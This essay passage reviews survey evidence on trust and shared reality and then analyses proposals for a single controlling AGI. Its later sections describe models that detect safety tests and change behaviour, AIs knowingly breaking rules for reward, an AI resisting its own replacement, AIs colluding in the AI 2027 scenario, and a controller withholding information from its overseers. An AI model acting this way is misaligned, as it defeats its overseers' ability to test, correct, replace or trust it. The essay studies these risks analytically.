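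Some countries had much larger falls in trust before generative AI existed. In Britain, trust in news fell from about half of respondents in 2015 to 28 per cent in 2020, a period that included the Brexit referendum, and has since partly recovered. In the United States, the polling company Gallup asks how much people trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2016, and was 28 per cent in 2025. AI could have contributed to the four-point drop since 2016, but the figure had already risen to 45 per cent and fallen back to 34 per cent between 2016 and 2022.

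Falling trust can also be a good sign. Suppose a town has one careful newspaper and one that invents stories, and 60 per cent of residents trust each. After a scandal, trust in the careful paper rises to 75 per cent and trust in the other falls to 25. Average trust has dropped by ten points, although residents are now much better at telling good information from bad. A survey question about trust in "most news" cannot show whether something similar has happened in a real country. Researchers would have to compare people's trust in each outlet with its accuracy.

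NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) notes that opinions of public broadcasters often divide along ideological lines, including in Germany, Spain, the United States and Britain. This is some evidence against the hopeful explanation that people are simply learning which broadcasters are accurate, since left and right should then be reaching similar conclusions. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) reports that audiences still value impartiality and independence, so the two sides may want the same things from journalism and disagree more about which outlets provide them.

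### Trust in government

Trust in government began to decline even earlier. Since 1958, American pollsters have asked whether people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" peaked at 77 per cent in 1964 and had fallen to about a quarter by 1980, after the Vietnam War and Watergate. According to the Pew Research Center, which compiles the series, the share has not risen above 30 per cent since 2007, and in September 2025 it was 17 per cent.

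Trust has declined less in other countries, and it has not declined for every institution. The political scientists Viktor Valgarðsson, Will Jennings and colleagues combined 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about thirteen. People seem to have lost more confidence in the politicians who make decisions than in the officials who carry them out. This matters for the claim that institutions are losing legitimacy, because a country can still settle many disputes if its citizens dislike parliament but obey the courts.

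These data end before generative AI. A late 2023 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 39 per cent of people in 30 member countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 44 per cent had low or no trust. In the countries also surveyed in 2021, trust had fallen by about two percentage points. Inflation or a few unpopular governments could easily explain a change that small.

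High trust does not prove that a society is healthy either. People in China regularly report some of the highest trust in government in the world, but they have few independent sources for checking what the government tells them, and some may be afraid to say they distrust it.

### Chatbots as a source of news

Few people get their news from chatbots so far. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10 per cent do so each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, and that only 1 per cent call AI their main source. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in Britain and the United States, where much of the alarm about AI and truth comes from.

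What chatbots tell their users about the news is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the recent fall in trust. AI-made videos and articles can still reach people who never open a chatbot, but surveys cannot easily measure this exposure because people often don't know when something they have seen was made by AI.

People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. Weekly use is 18 per cent among the most intensive news consumers and 7 per cent among people who get news once a day. Weekly use is also above average on the far left (16 per cent) and the far right (15 per cent), which the institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news. Most users probably still see the same headlines as other people. This may change as younger people grow older, since 17 per cent of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest.

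What people use chatbots for matters as well as how much they use them. A third of users ask chatbots to judge whether a news source is reliable, so the answers can influence what they believe from every other source. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A chatbot may well be a better guide than a government-controlled newspaper, but if people stop trusting their own press and all turn to a few foreign AI companies, they become vulnerable to the kind of shared error that the formal models describe.

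Only 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, with 44 per cent of chatbot users trusting it and 17 per cent of everyone else. Users may have learned that chatbots are fairly accurate, or people already inclined to trust chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The non-users' caution is reasonable, given the mistakes fact-checkers have found in chatbots' answers about breaking news.

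Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people rely on. The institute found that trust and use are much less closely linked for social media than for chatbots, because people come across news on social media while doing something else. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, and many people who get news there don't trust it much. AI could become influential in the same way. The survey asked about standalone chatbots, but search engines now show AI summaries above their results, and people who say they distrust AI may read several of these summaries a day.

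Publishers worry that people who get an answer from a chatbot will not go on to read the original article. In 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media. Most of the gap arises because only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, roughly four in nine said they always or often click through, and they were more likely than users of search or social media to do so to verify something. People tend to overstate habits they consider responsible, and the institute warns that these answers may not match actual behaviour.

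### Do the parties disagree about facts?

Pollsters have tracked factual disagreement over time less than they have tracked trust, and the best repeated measures of it are American. Disagreement about facts is much older than AI. Inflation in the United States fell from over 13 per cent in 1980 to about 4 per cent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey that the political scientist Larry Bartels later analysed, more than half of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse.

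More recently, polls by the *Washington Post* and the University of Maryland asked whether Joe Biden's election in 2020 was legitimate. In December 2021, 94 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans said that it was. Two years later the figures were 91 and 31 per cent, a gap of 60 points, up from 55. This increase is weak evidence of an effect from ChatGPT, which was released between the two polls, because Donald Trump had been telling his supporters since November 2020 that the election was stolen, and the increase is small enough to be partly chance.

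Survey answers can exaggerate such gaps because some people answer to support their party. In experiments published in 2015, the political scientist John Bullock and three colleagues offered people small payments for answering factual questions about politics correctly, and sometimes for admitting they did not know. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Many respondents apparently knew or suspected that their party's answer was wrong.

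That is reassuring about what people privately believe but less so about shared reality. If a Republican privately accepts an election result but tells pollsters and neighbours that it was stolen, Democrats have no reason to think he accepts it. In 2018, Pew found that 78 per cent of Americans thought Republican and Democratic voters could not agree even on basic facts. If they are wrong, Americans share more facts than they realise, but they may still fail to act together, like the power companies in the coordination example.

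We can't calculate from these polls what share of all facts people still agree on, because pollsters ask about disputed facts and not about those nearly everyone accepts. Shared reality could be large and stable overall while shrinking on the few questions that decide elections. To detect that, researchers would have to choose a broad set of checkable facts in advance and ask about them every year in many countries. They would also have to ask people how they expect their opponents to answer.

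### What AI researchers fear

AI researchers are more worried about false information than about a machine takeover, at least when asked about both. In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, released *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered 21 months earlier, in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded.

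The survey listed things AI might cause over the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. Eighty-three per cent of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

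These worries did not grow between surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 edition of AI Impacts' survey, which had 2,778 respondents. America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns* gives the corresponding figures as 86 per cent for false information and 79 per cent for manipulation. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Growing fear of deepfakes probably does not explain that rise.

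The questions also don't cover how one danger would lead to another. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an earlier edition of the survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both points are fair, but van Erven's matters more here. A researcher can be extremely concerned about false information because it ruins elections, and separately fear extinction from engineered viruses. Her answers would not support the claim that false information leads to extinction.

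Survey results also depend heavily on the question format. In a different survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words. Only 8.8 per cent of the answers were about misinformation, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and Portfolio reports that 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who selects "substantial concern" for false information on a list may not think of it first when answering an open question.

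Survey results depend just as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, around ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already. AI Impacts' own sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Nobody knows how the nine in ten who did not respond would have answered.

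*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares a new survey of AI practitioners and the public with one by Pew. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys, even though practitioners in the new survey were less positive about AI's long-term impact than Pew's experts. Of the practitioners, 33 per cent viewed that impact favourably, compared with 56 per cent of Pew's experts.

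### From concern to probability

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave false or misleading information an average 12.8 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions against AI risks. The estimate fell to 10 per cent or less if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

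"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The world economy has recovered from much larger losses than $100 billion, so the estimate is weak evidence about permanent catastrophe. The researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, and the researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

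The study also asked the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. In all, 21.6 per cent picked "loss of consensus reality", compared with 22.1 per cent for deliberate disinformation and 26.8 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If the experts had chosen at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The experts take the erosion of shared reality seriously, but nearly four in five put three other risks ahead of it.

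A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It concluded that AI-written material can change people's beliefs about as well as human writing in experiments, and that manipulation with AI is documented in the real world but not yet widespread. On human autonomy, it cited early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept a machine's answer without checking it. Its judgement is more cautious than the 83 per cent figure might suggest because the panel assessed what had already happened, while AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years.

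The panel also warned that new abilities can appear suddenly as AI improves, and that researchers disagree about how predictable these are. Expert opinion can therefore quickly become outdated. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the newer models in the conspiracy experiments had been released.

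## The case for a single controlling AGI

The best-known arguments for putting one powerful agency in charge of civilisation's safety begin with the danger of weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the main texts between 2005 and 2019. They worried that new technology would let a few people do enormous damage while nobody had the power to stop them. The erosion of shared reality adds to their case because it is another reason to doubt that people will act together in time.

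### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower, or even a moral code whose followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. People living under a singleton could pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and most people would hardly notice it.

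All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could order the ten power companies in the earlier example to disconnect. Bostrom's examples of such problems include arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. The trend is less clear than he suggests, since empires have also broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

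### The urn of inventions

In 2019, Bostrom made a more urgent argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than wisdom.

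His main example is nuclear weapons. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the American government had closed every physics department, students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have discovered it too. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but there would have been far too much to collect.

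The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they affect countries' vital security interests.
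- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatens a permanent catastrophe. He chose this lower threshold because he wanted to know when drastic precautions become reasonable. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

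Weapons that are easy to make are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might also reward whichever country strikes first. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in this category, since a developer might launch an unsafe AI to avoid losing to someone even less careful. Millions of people might each do something slightly harmful that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology might have a hidden danger. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, when American scientists had expected about 6.

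### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers stopping all research unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This delays the danger but does not remove it if destruction remains easier than defence.

Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of such people needed to cause devastation is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Then 8,000 would be enough about 65 per cent of the time. If a hugely successful programme of education and psychiatric care halved their number, 4,000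 would still be enough about 60 per cent of the time.

Police would therefore have to intercept these people with extraordinary reliability. If each of the 8,000 tried once to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. If one success could kill billions, as an engineered virus might, police would need about a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

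Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch police or a drone. Software blurs intimate images, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that, at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

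One country's police could not protect the world if another country refused to watch its own citizens. If each of about 195 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a surveillance treaty, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 14 per cent. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities would require global governance strong enough to compel states, as well as policing strong enough to stop individuals.

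Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until the danger became obvious. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A dangerous biological discovery might leave governments only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system beforehand and keep it mostly switched off, though he accepts that this would make oppression easier.

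Bostrom's paper gives a reason for having a powerful guardian, but it does not propose a controlling AGI. In his Panopticon, AI sorts the recordings and people decide what to do about them. He deliberately says little about the dangers of stronger surveillance and global governance, so he reaches no overall verdict on whether they would be desirable. Goertzel had already described a guardian that was a machine.

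### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggests building an AGI to protect people from one another and from their technology while they work out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. He wants to delay the Singularity, the point when AI might advance so fast that nobody could predict what would follow.

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, which Goertzel calls mildly superhuman. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems around the world, both online and physical. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, describes this as final control of all robots, which is a little stronger than Goertzel's wording.

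The AGI's programmed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would also stop people from developing any technology that might prevent it from doing its job.

Several restrictions are meant to keep the Nanny safe. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to take seriously any suggestion from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals.

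Finally, the Nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to a human government. Goertzel says people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries if they still did not know how to build a safe successor. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a version designed to prevent the Singularity forever, which would be a form of lock-in even if it treated everyone well.

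Goertzel calls the idea odious and says a large part of him rebels against it. He compares it to government, which people did not need in the Stone Age but need now that there are more of them with more dangerous technology. In 2011, he thought researchers could build a Nanny in a couple of decades. Either one party would then impose it on everyone, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they had before. He hoped the governments would cooperate once their leaders saw the dangers more clearly.

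By 2026 Goertzel was arguing for a very different design. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he recommends an open AGI that runs on ordinary computers around the world, with no central owner. Outsiders could inspect its reasoning, and a "constitutional collective" would govern it under rules that also limited the collective's own power. He argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance, while a network is more likely to reflect the interests of its many participants. Anyone who copied the software and left would lose the shared knowledge and cooperation that made the network powerful.

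Goertzel is building a system of this kind, called Hyperon, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion. He also admits that such a network might not prevent the kind of attack that worried him in 2011. An AI a tenth as capable as the network might be able to help terrorists make a biological weapon, and no network can recall a virus after its release. His later essay therefore leaves the original problem unsolved, although he now recommends something other than the Nanny.

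### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's and Goertzel's reasoning can be combined into one argument for a single controlling AGI:

1. Some technologies will let small groups cause intolerable destruction.
2. People coordinate too slowly, or too badly, to stop them.
3. One sufficiently powerful AI could stop them.
4. People could make that AI trustworthy.
5. The alternatives are worse.

If all five are true, people have a strong reason to build the AI and give it the power it needs.

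Some evidence supports the premise about small groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper argues that AI could help a similar group do far more damage, and that attackers have an advantage in biology because a virus spreads by itself while a cure takes time to develop. The attack shows that some people want to commit mass murder, but it fell far short of destroying a civilisation, so the premise depends on future technology making that much easier.

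The loss of shared reality most directly strengthens the premise about coordination. Even a government with good laws and capable police cannot organise a quick response if half the population thinks the warning is fake. The evidence is mixed. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from the company responsible, but Taiwan acted against fraudulent advertising within months.

An AI could avoid several delays that affect people. If the Panopticon needed one human officer for every thousand people, it would employ eight million officers worldwide, and they would have to share information across borders and agree on what it meant. A single AI could watch everywhere and act immediately on its own conclusions. It would not need the public to believe a warning before stopping an attack. To explain how the Nanny could recognise dangerous inventions, Goertzel compares it to an intelligent person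 supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

Goertzel thinks the AI could be trusted because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and a machine built to pursue fixed goals would have no reason to become greedy. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that remained friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent, although Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have argued that building one would raise most of the same problems. Goertzel had in mind an AI whose designers write down its goals explicitly, and he conceded in 2011 that the task might be harder if they poorly understood how the AI worked. That qualification is serious because, in his 2026 essay, he describes the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, as pretty much a black box.

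The final premise compares a guardian with the alternatives, so a guardian could be dangerous and still be the best choice. Goertzel doubts that governments could enforce selective limits on dangerous research without a Nanny. He expects that if one country stopped its research altogether, its rivals would continue. He also thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that reliably shares human values.

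Small risks also accumulate over the two centuries he has in mind. Suppose the world without a guardian has a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe each year, which comes to about 33 per cent over 200 years. If a guardian reduced the annual risk to 0.05 per cent, the total would be about 10 per cent. Building it would then lower the overall risk if the chance of the guardian itself causing a permanent catastrophe was below about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones, but they show why someone who expects the world to be very dangerous might accept even a rather dangerous guardian.

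Loss of shared reality strengthens the case for a single controlling AGI, because most of the alternatives depend on people agreeing about facts. For example, a treaty to pause AI research works only if each country believes the inspectors who say that the others have paused. But the loss is little evidence that a sufficiently powerful AI is possible, and it would make it harder for people to agree that any particular AI was trustworthy.

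### Competition and human values

Bostrom's early paper contains another argument for a singleton, which would apply even if no terrorist ever obtained a terrible weapon. He argues that evolution does not necessarily favour what people value, and that a singleton could prevent bad outcomes by deliberately changing which traits help survival and reproduction.

Suppose that most of the economy belongs to organisations that spend part of their income on art, leisure and care for people who cannot work, and they grow by 3 per cent a year. A few automated firms, with 1 per cent of the economy, reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent. The automated firms would have half the economy after about 240 years and 99 per cent after about 480. This would happen even if nobody attacked anyone or decided that art and leisure were worthless.

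One country could tax the automated firms until they grew no faster than other firms. But the automated firms might move abroad, or a country that did not tax them might become rich enough to dominate its neighbours. A singleton could apply the tax everywhere, and it could limit the competition behind gradual disempowerment in the same way.

The claim that only a singleton could prevent this is partly true by definition. Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that a universal moral code could qualify if its followers could monitor and enforce it effectively. The argument therefore supports some reliable way of limiting competition worldwide, such as a world republic or a very strong set of rules, but it does not establish that a single AI should be in charge.

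### Who would command it

A single controlling AGI could obey one government or company, obey an international body, or act on its own judgement using values people gave it. Each arrangement would require trust in different people and machines.

The "Monopoly" strategy described by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to command by one government. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the government would direct AI chips to a research compound in the American desert, where top scientists would build a superintelligence and give the United States a lasting advantage over every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the plan, mainly because they expect rivals to try to stop it. National dominance is also a different goal from protecting civilisation, though a country that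 achieved it would also have the power to protect civilisation.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, includes a "slowdown" ending in which a superintelligence serves a small committee of American officials and leaders of a company called OpenBrain. The committee gains power over humanity's future and happens to use it largely for good. Even a perfectly obedient AI would be safe only if the committee members were trustworthy. AI 2027 says that this ending is not a recommendation.

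Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a proposed international consortium, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. It resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Member countries could pool their chips and scientists, and a council could decide what the resulting AI was allowed to do. More people would have a say than under the Monopoly strategy, but governments would first need much of the cooperation that the guardian is supposed to replace.

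Goertzel's Nanny would act on its own judgement. People could tell it that it had misunderstood its goals, but it would decide whether they were right. This arrangement would depend least on the good character of a ruler or council and most on whether the designers had given the AI the right values.

The "race" ending of AI 2027 shows how an AI that looks like a guardian under international control might serve the goals of other AIs instead. The United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a jointly built one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. But the rival AIs negotiate the deal, and Consensus-1 serves a compromise between their goals, which neither country chose. It later releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

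A comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a separate scenario, describes a more benign Consensus-1. This version rules Earth and enforces a treaty that limits two other AIs to 25 and 50 per cent of space resources. People can use the rest through companies and markets, and a robotic police force deals with any human or machine that takes more than the treaty allows.

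## Would a single controlling AGI keep civilisation safe?

The benign Consensus-1 keeps the peace because somebody gave it suitable goals, nobody has captured it since, and the world survived the struggle to build it. A real controlling AGI would need the same luck, and its goals would have to stay suitable and its control uncaptured for as long as it ruled. This does not settle whether people should build one, because a world of rival states and companies is also dangerous. An objection to the controller matters only to the extent that, even after the best reply, it gives reason to think a permanent failure is more likely.

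### Giving it the right goals

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making an AI Nanny safe would require most of the work needed to make any superintelligence safe. Goertzel's restrictions would reduce the danger that the Nanny loses its original aims while rewriting itself, but its designers would still have to specify what protecting people means and make sure the AI adopted that aim rather than a different one that produced the same behaviour in training. The aim would also have to make sense in unforeseen circumstances. An AI whose goal was to prevent deaths from engineered viruses might close every virology laboratory, including those that develop vaccines.

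Developers cannot simply read an AI's aims by looking inside it. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward the behaviour they want. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Tests may not reveal which goal a model has, because leading models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. The evidence Rendall and colleagues cite for this includes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

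A safety test provides little evidence if the AI can recognise it. Suppose designers think there is a 70 per cent chance that their controller has safe goals, and that a safe controller always passes. A pass raises their confidence to about 96 per cent if an unsafe controller would pass only 10 per cent of the time, but to only about 71 per cent if an unsafe controller usually recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time.

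AIs also sometimes knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them earn a reward, according to Rendall and colleagues. Their evidence includes reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published in August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. A controlling AGI would probably run as many copies, and tests of a single copy might miss what many did together. Its designers could not assume that the copies would stop one another from breaking the rules.

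Even a test that works helps only if people can act on the result. Suppose a company finds, shortly before releasing a new model, that it does not reliably keep to its authorised tasks. The company can hold the model back because the model cannot stop it from doing so. A controlling AGI strong enough to stop any rival might also be able to prevent its own replacement, so its designers would have to find every serious fault before they switched it on.

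In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore calls scenarios in which a well-meaning AI turns harmful logically incoherent and therefore extremely implausible. He argues that an AI clever enough to run the world would surely notice that people who asked it to make them happy did not mean a permanent supply of drugs. This is a good argument against crude misunderstandings, but a weak one against an AI that understands what its designers meant and pursues something else, as a salesman may understand what a bonus scheme is for and still exploit it.

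A better reply is that a controller might be safe without being perfectly aligned. The usual reason to expect a misaligned AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take this argument seriously but accept that some systems may be less inclined to extreme power-seeking. An AI might rely on habits learned for particular situations instead of making long plans. Or it might have a "closed-ended" goal, limited in time and space, such as having fun tonight.

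A guardian AGI would lack most of this safety, because it has to make plans to anticipate clever attackers, and stopping every dangerous rival everywhere for two centuries is a very open-ended task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that taking over the world has drawbacks for an AI as well as benefits, so a moderate amount of power may serve its goals just as well. The designers of a controlling AGI would already have spared it most of those drawbacks by giving it the robots and the surveillance network.

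### The people who command it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, while an aligned one gives whoever commands it unmatched power over everyone else. If the AI's "alignment target", their term for the group whose goals it pursues, is one government, it has no reason to spare outsiders whose interests get in the way. Better alignment also makes an aspiring dictator's plans easier to carry out, because an AGI that ignored instructions would be of little use to them.

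The danger exists in democracies too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who control it the same advantage over their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might make an "unshakable totalitarian regime" possible.

In principle, the dilemma can be avoided by aligning the AI with everyone whose interests count morally, which leaves no outsiders for it to ignore. But somebody has to build and maintain such an AI, and many of the methods for aligning it can also be used to realign it to different goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that earlier training produced. A model's designers, or anyone who steals it, can retrain it in this way, whereas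 ordinary users can mostly only try to trick it.

The AI could perhaps refuse such changes. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between a statically aligned AI, which keeps the goals its target had at one time, and a dynamically aligned AI, which changes its goals as its target does. A usurper could do much more with a dynamically aligned AI, because it would follow him through every stage of a long plan. A statically aligned AI might resist him, but it would equally resist a whole population that had honestly changed its mind.

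Dividing control among many people is a more promising reply. Ten people in different countries could hold keys to the controller, and seven would have to agree before it accepted a new order. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least seven are corrupt is about one in 110,000. People would also want an easy way to stop a controller that was going wrong, so any three keyholders might be able to suspend it. But the chance that at least three are corrupt is 7 per cent, and they could then switch off the world's protection on the day of an attack. Requiring more keys for a suspension would reduce that risk, but it would also make the controller harder to stop in an emergency.

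The calculation also assumes that nobody can corrupt the keyholders as a group, but a very persuasive controller might manage it. Some protection would have to come from hardware. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and working on power-sharing agreements before AGI arrives, because afterwards may be too late. If each country could disconnect its part of the machine, a coup would be much harder and the controller would be much less able to overrule those countries. The world would then still be largely plural.

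### Judging a guardian on its own evidence

Even honest keyholders would have to know when to use their keys, and they would depend mainly on the controller for information about its own performance. Suppose it reports that it stopped forty attempts to make a biological weapon last year, but withholds the details because they might help the next attempt. The keyholders could not tell whether there had been forty plots or none. A year without attacks would be consistent with either, so they could not judge whether the controller was needed.

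Australia faced a milder version of this problem after the Medicare breach, when it depended on OpenAI's records to learn what an agent had done. But Australia had a parliament, a press and investigators that OpenAI did not control. People under a controlling AGI would have such institutions only if its designers had deliberately protected them.

Governments could check a controller without relying on its reports by keeping their own satellites, disease monitoring and statistics, and by storing the controller's records where it could not alter them. Inspectors could plant 100 fake plots and count how many the controller caught. If it caught 98 and could not tell the fakes from real plots, they would have good evidence of its competence. They would learn less about whether it was stopping harmless projects or quietly discouraging critics. To find that out, they would need to hear from the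 people affected, who would need to feel safe enough to complain.

Independent checks also conflict with the controller's purpose, because it is supposed to stop any rival. An AI that could audit the controller thoroughly might also be able to challenge it. An auditor built on the same model would be less of a threat but might share the controller's errors. The designers would have to allow at least one powerful auditor built on a different model, and accept some of the risk the controller was meant to remove.

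A trusted controlling AGI might even repair shared reality, since everyone could accept its account of events and know that others accepted it too. That would help people act together on any problem it reported. But if the controller itself was the problem, people might agree about everything else and fail to recognise the danger it posed.

### How much one controller could know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because they lack the knowledge people have of their own circumstances. A factory manager knows which machine is about to fail and which supplier delivers late. Prices let others benefit from such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

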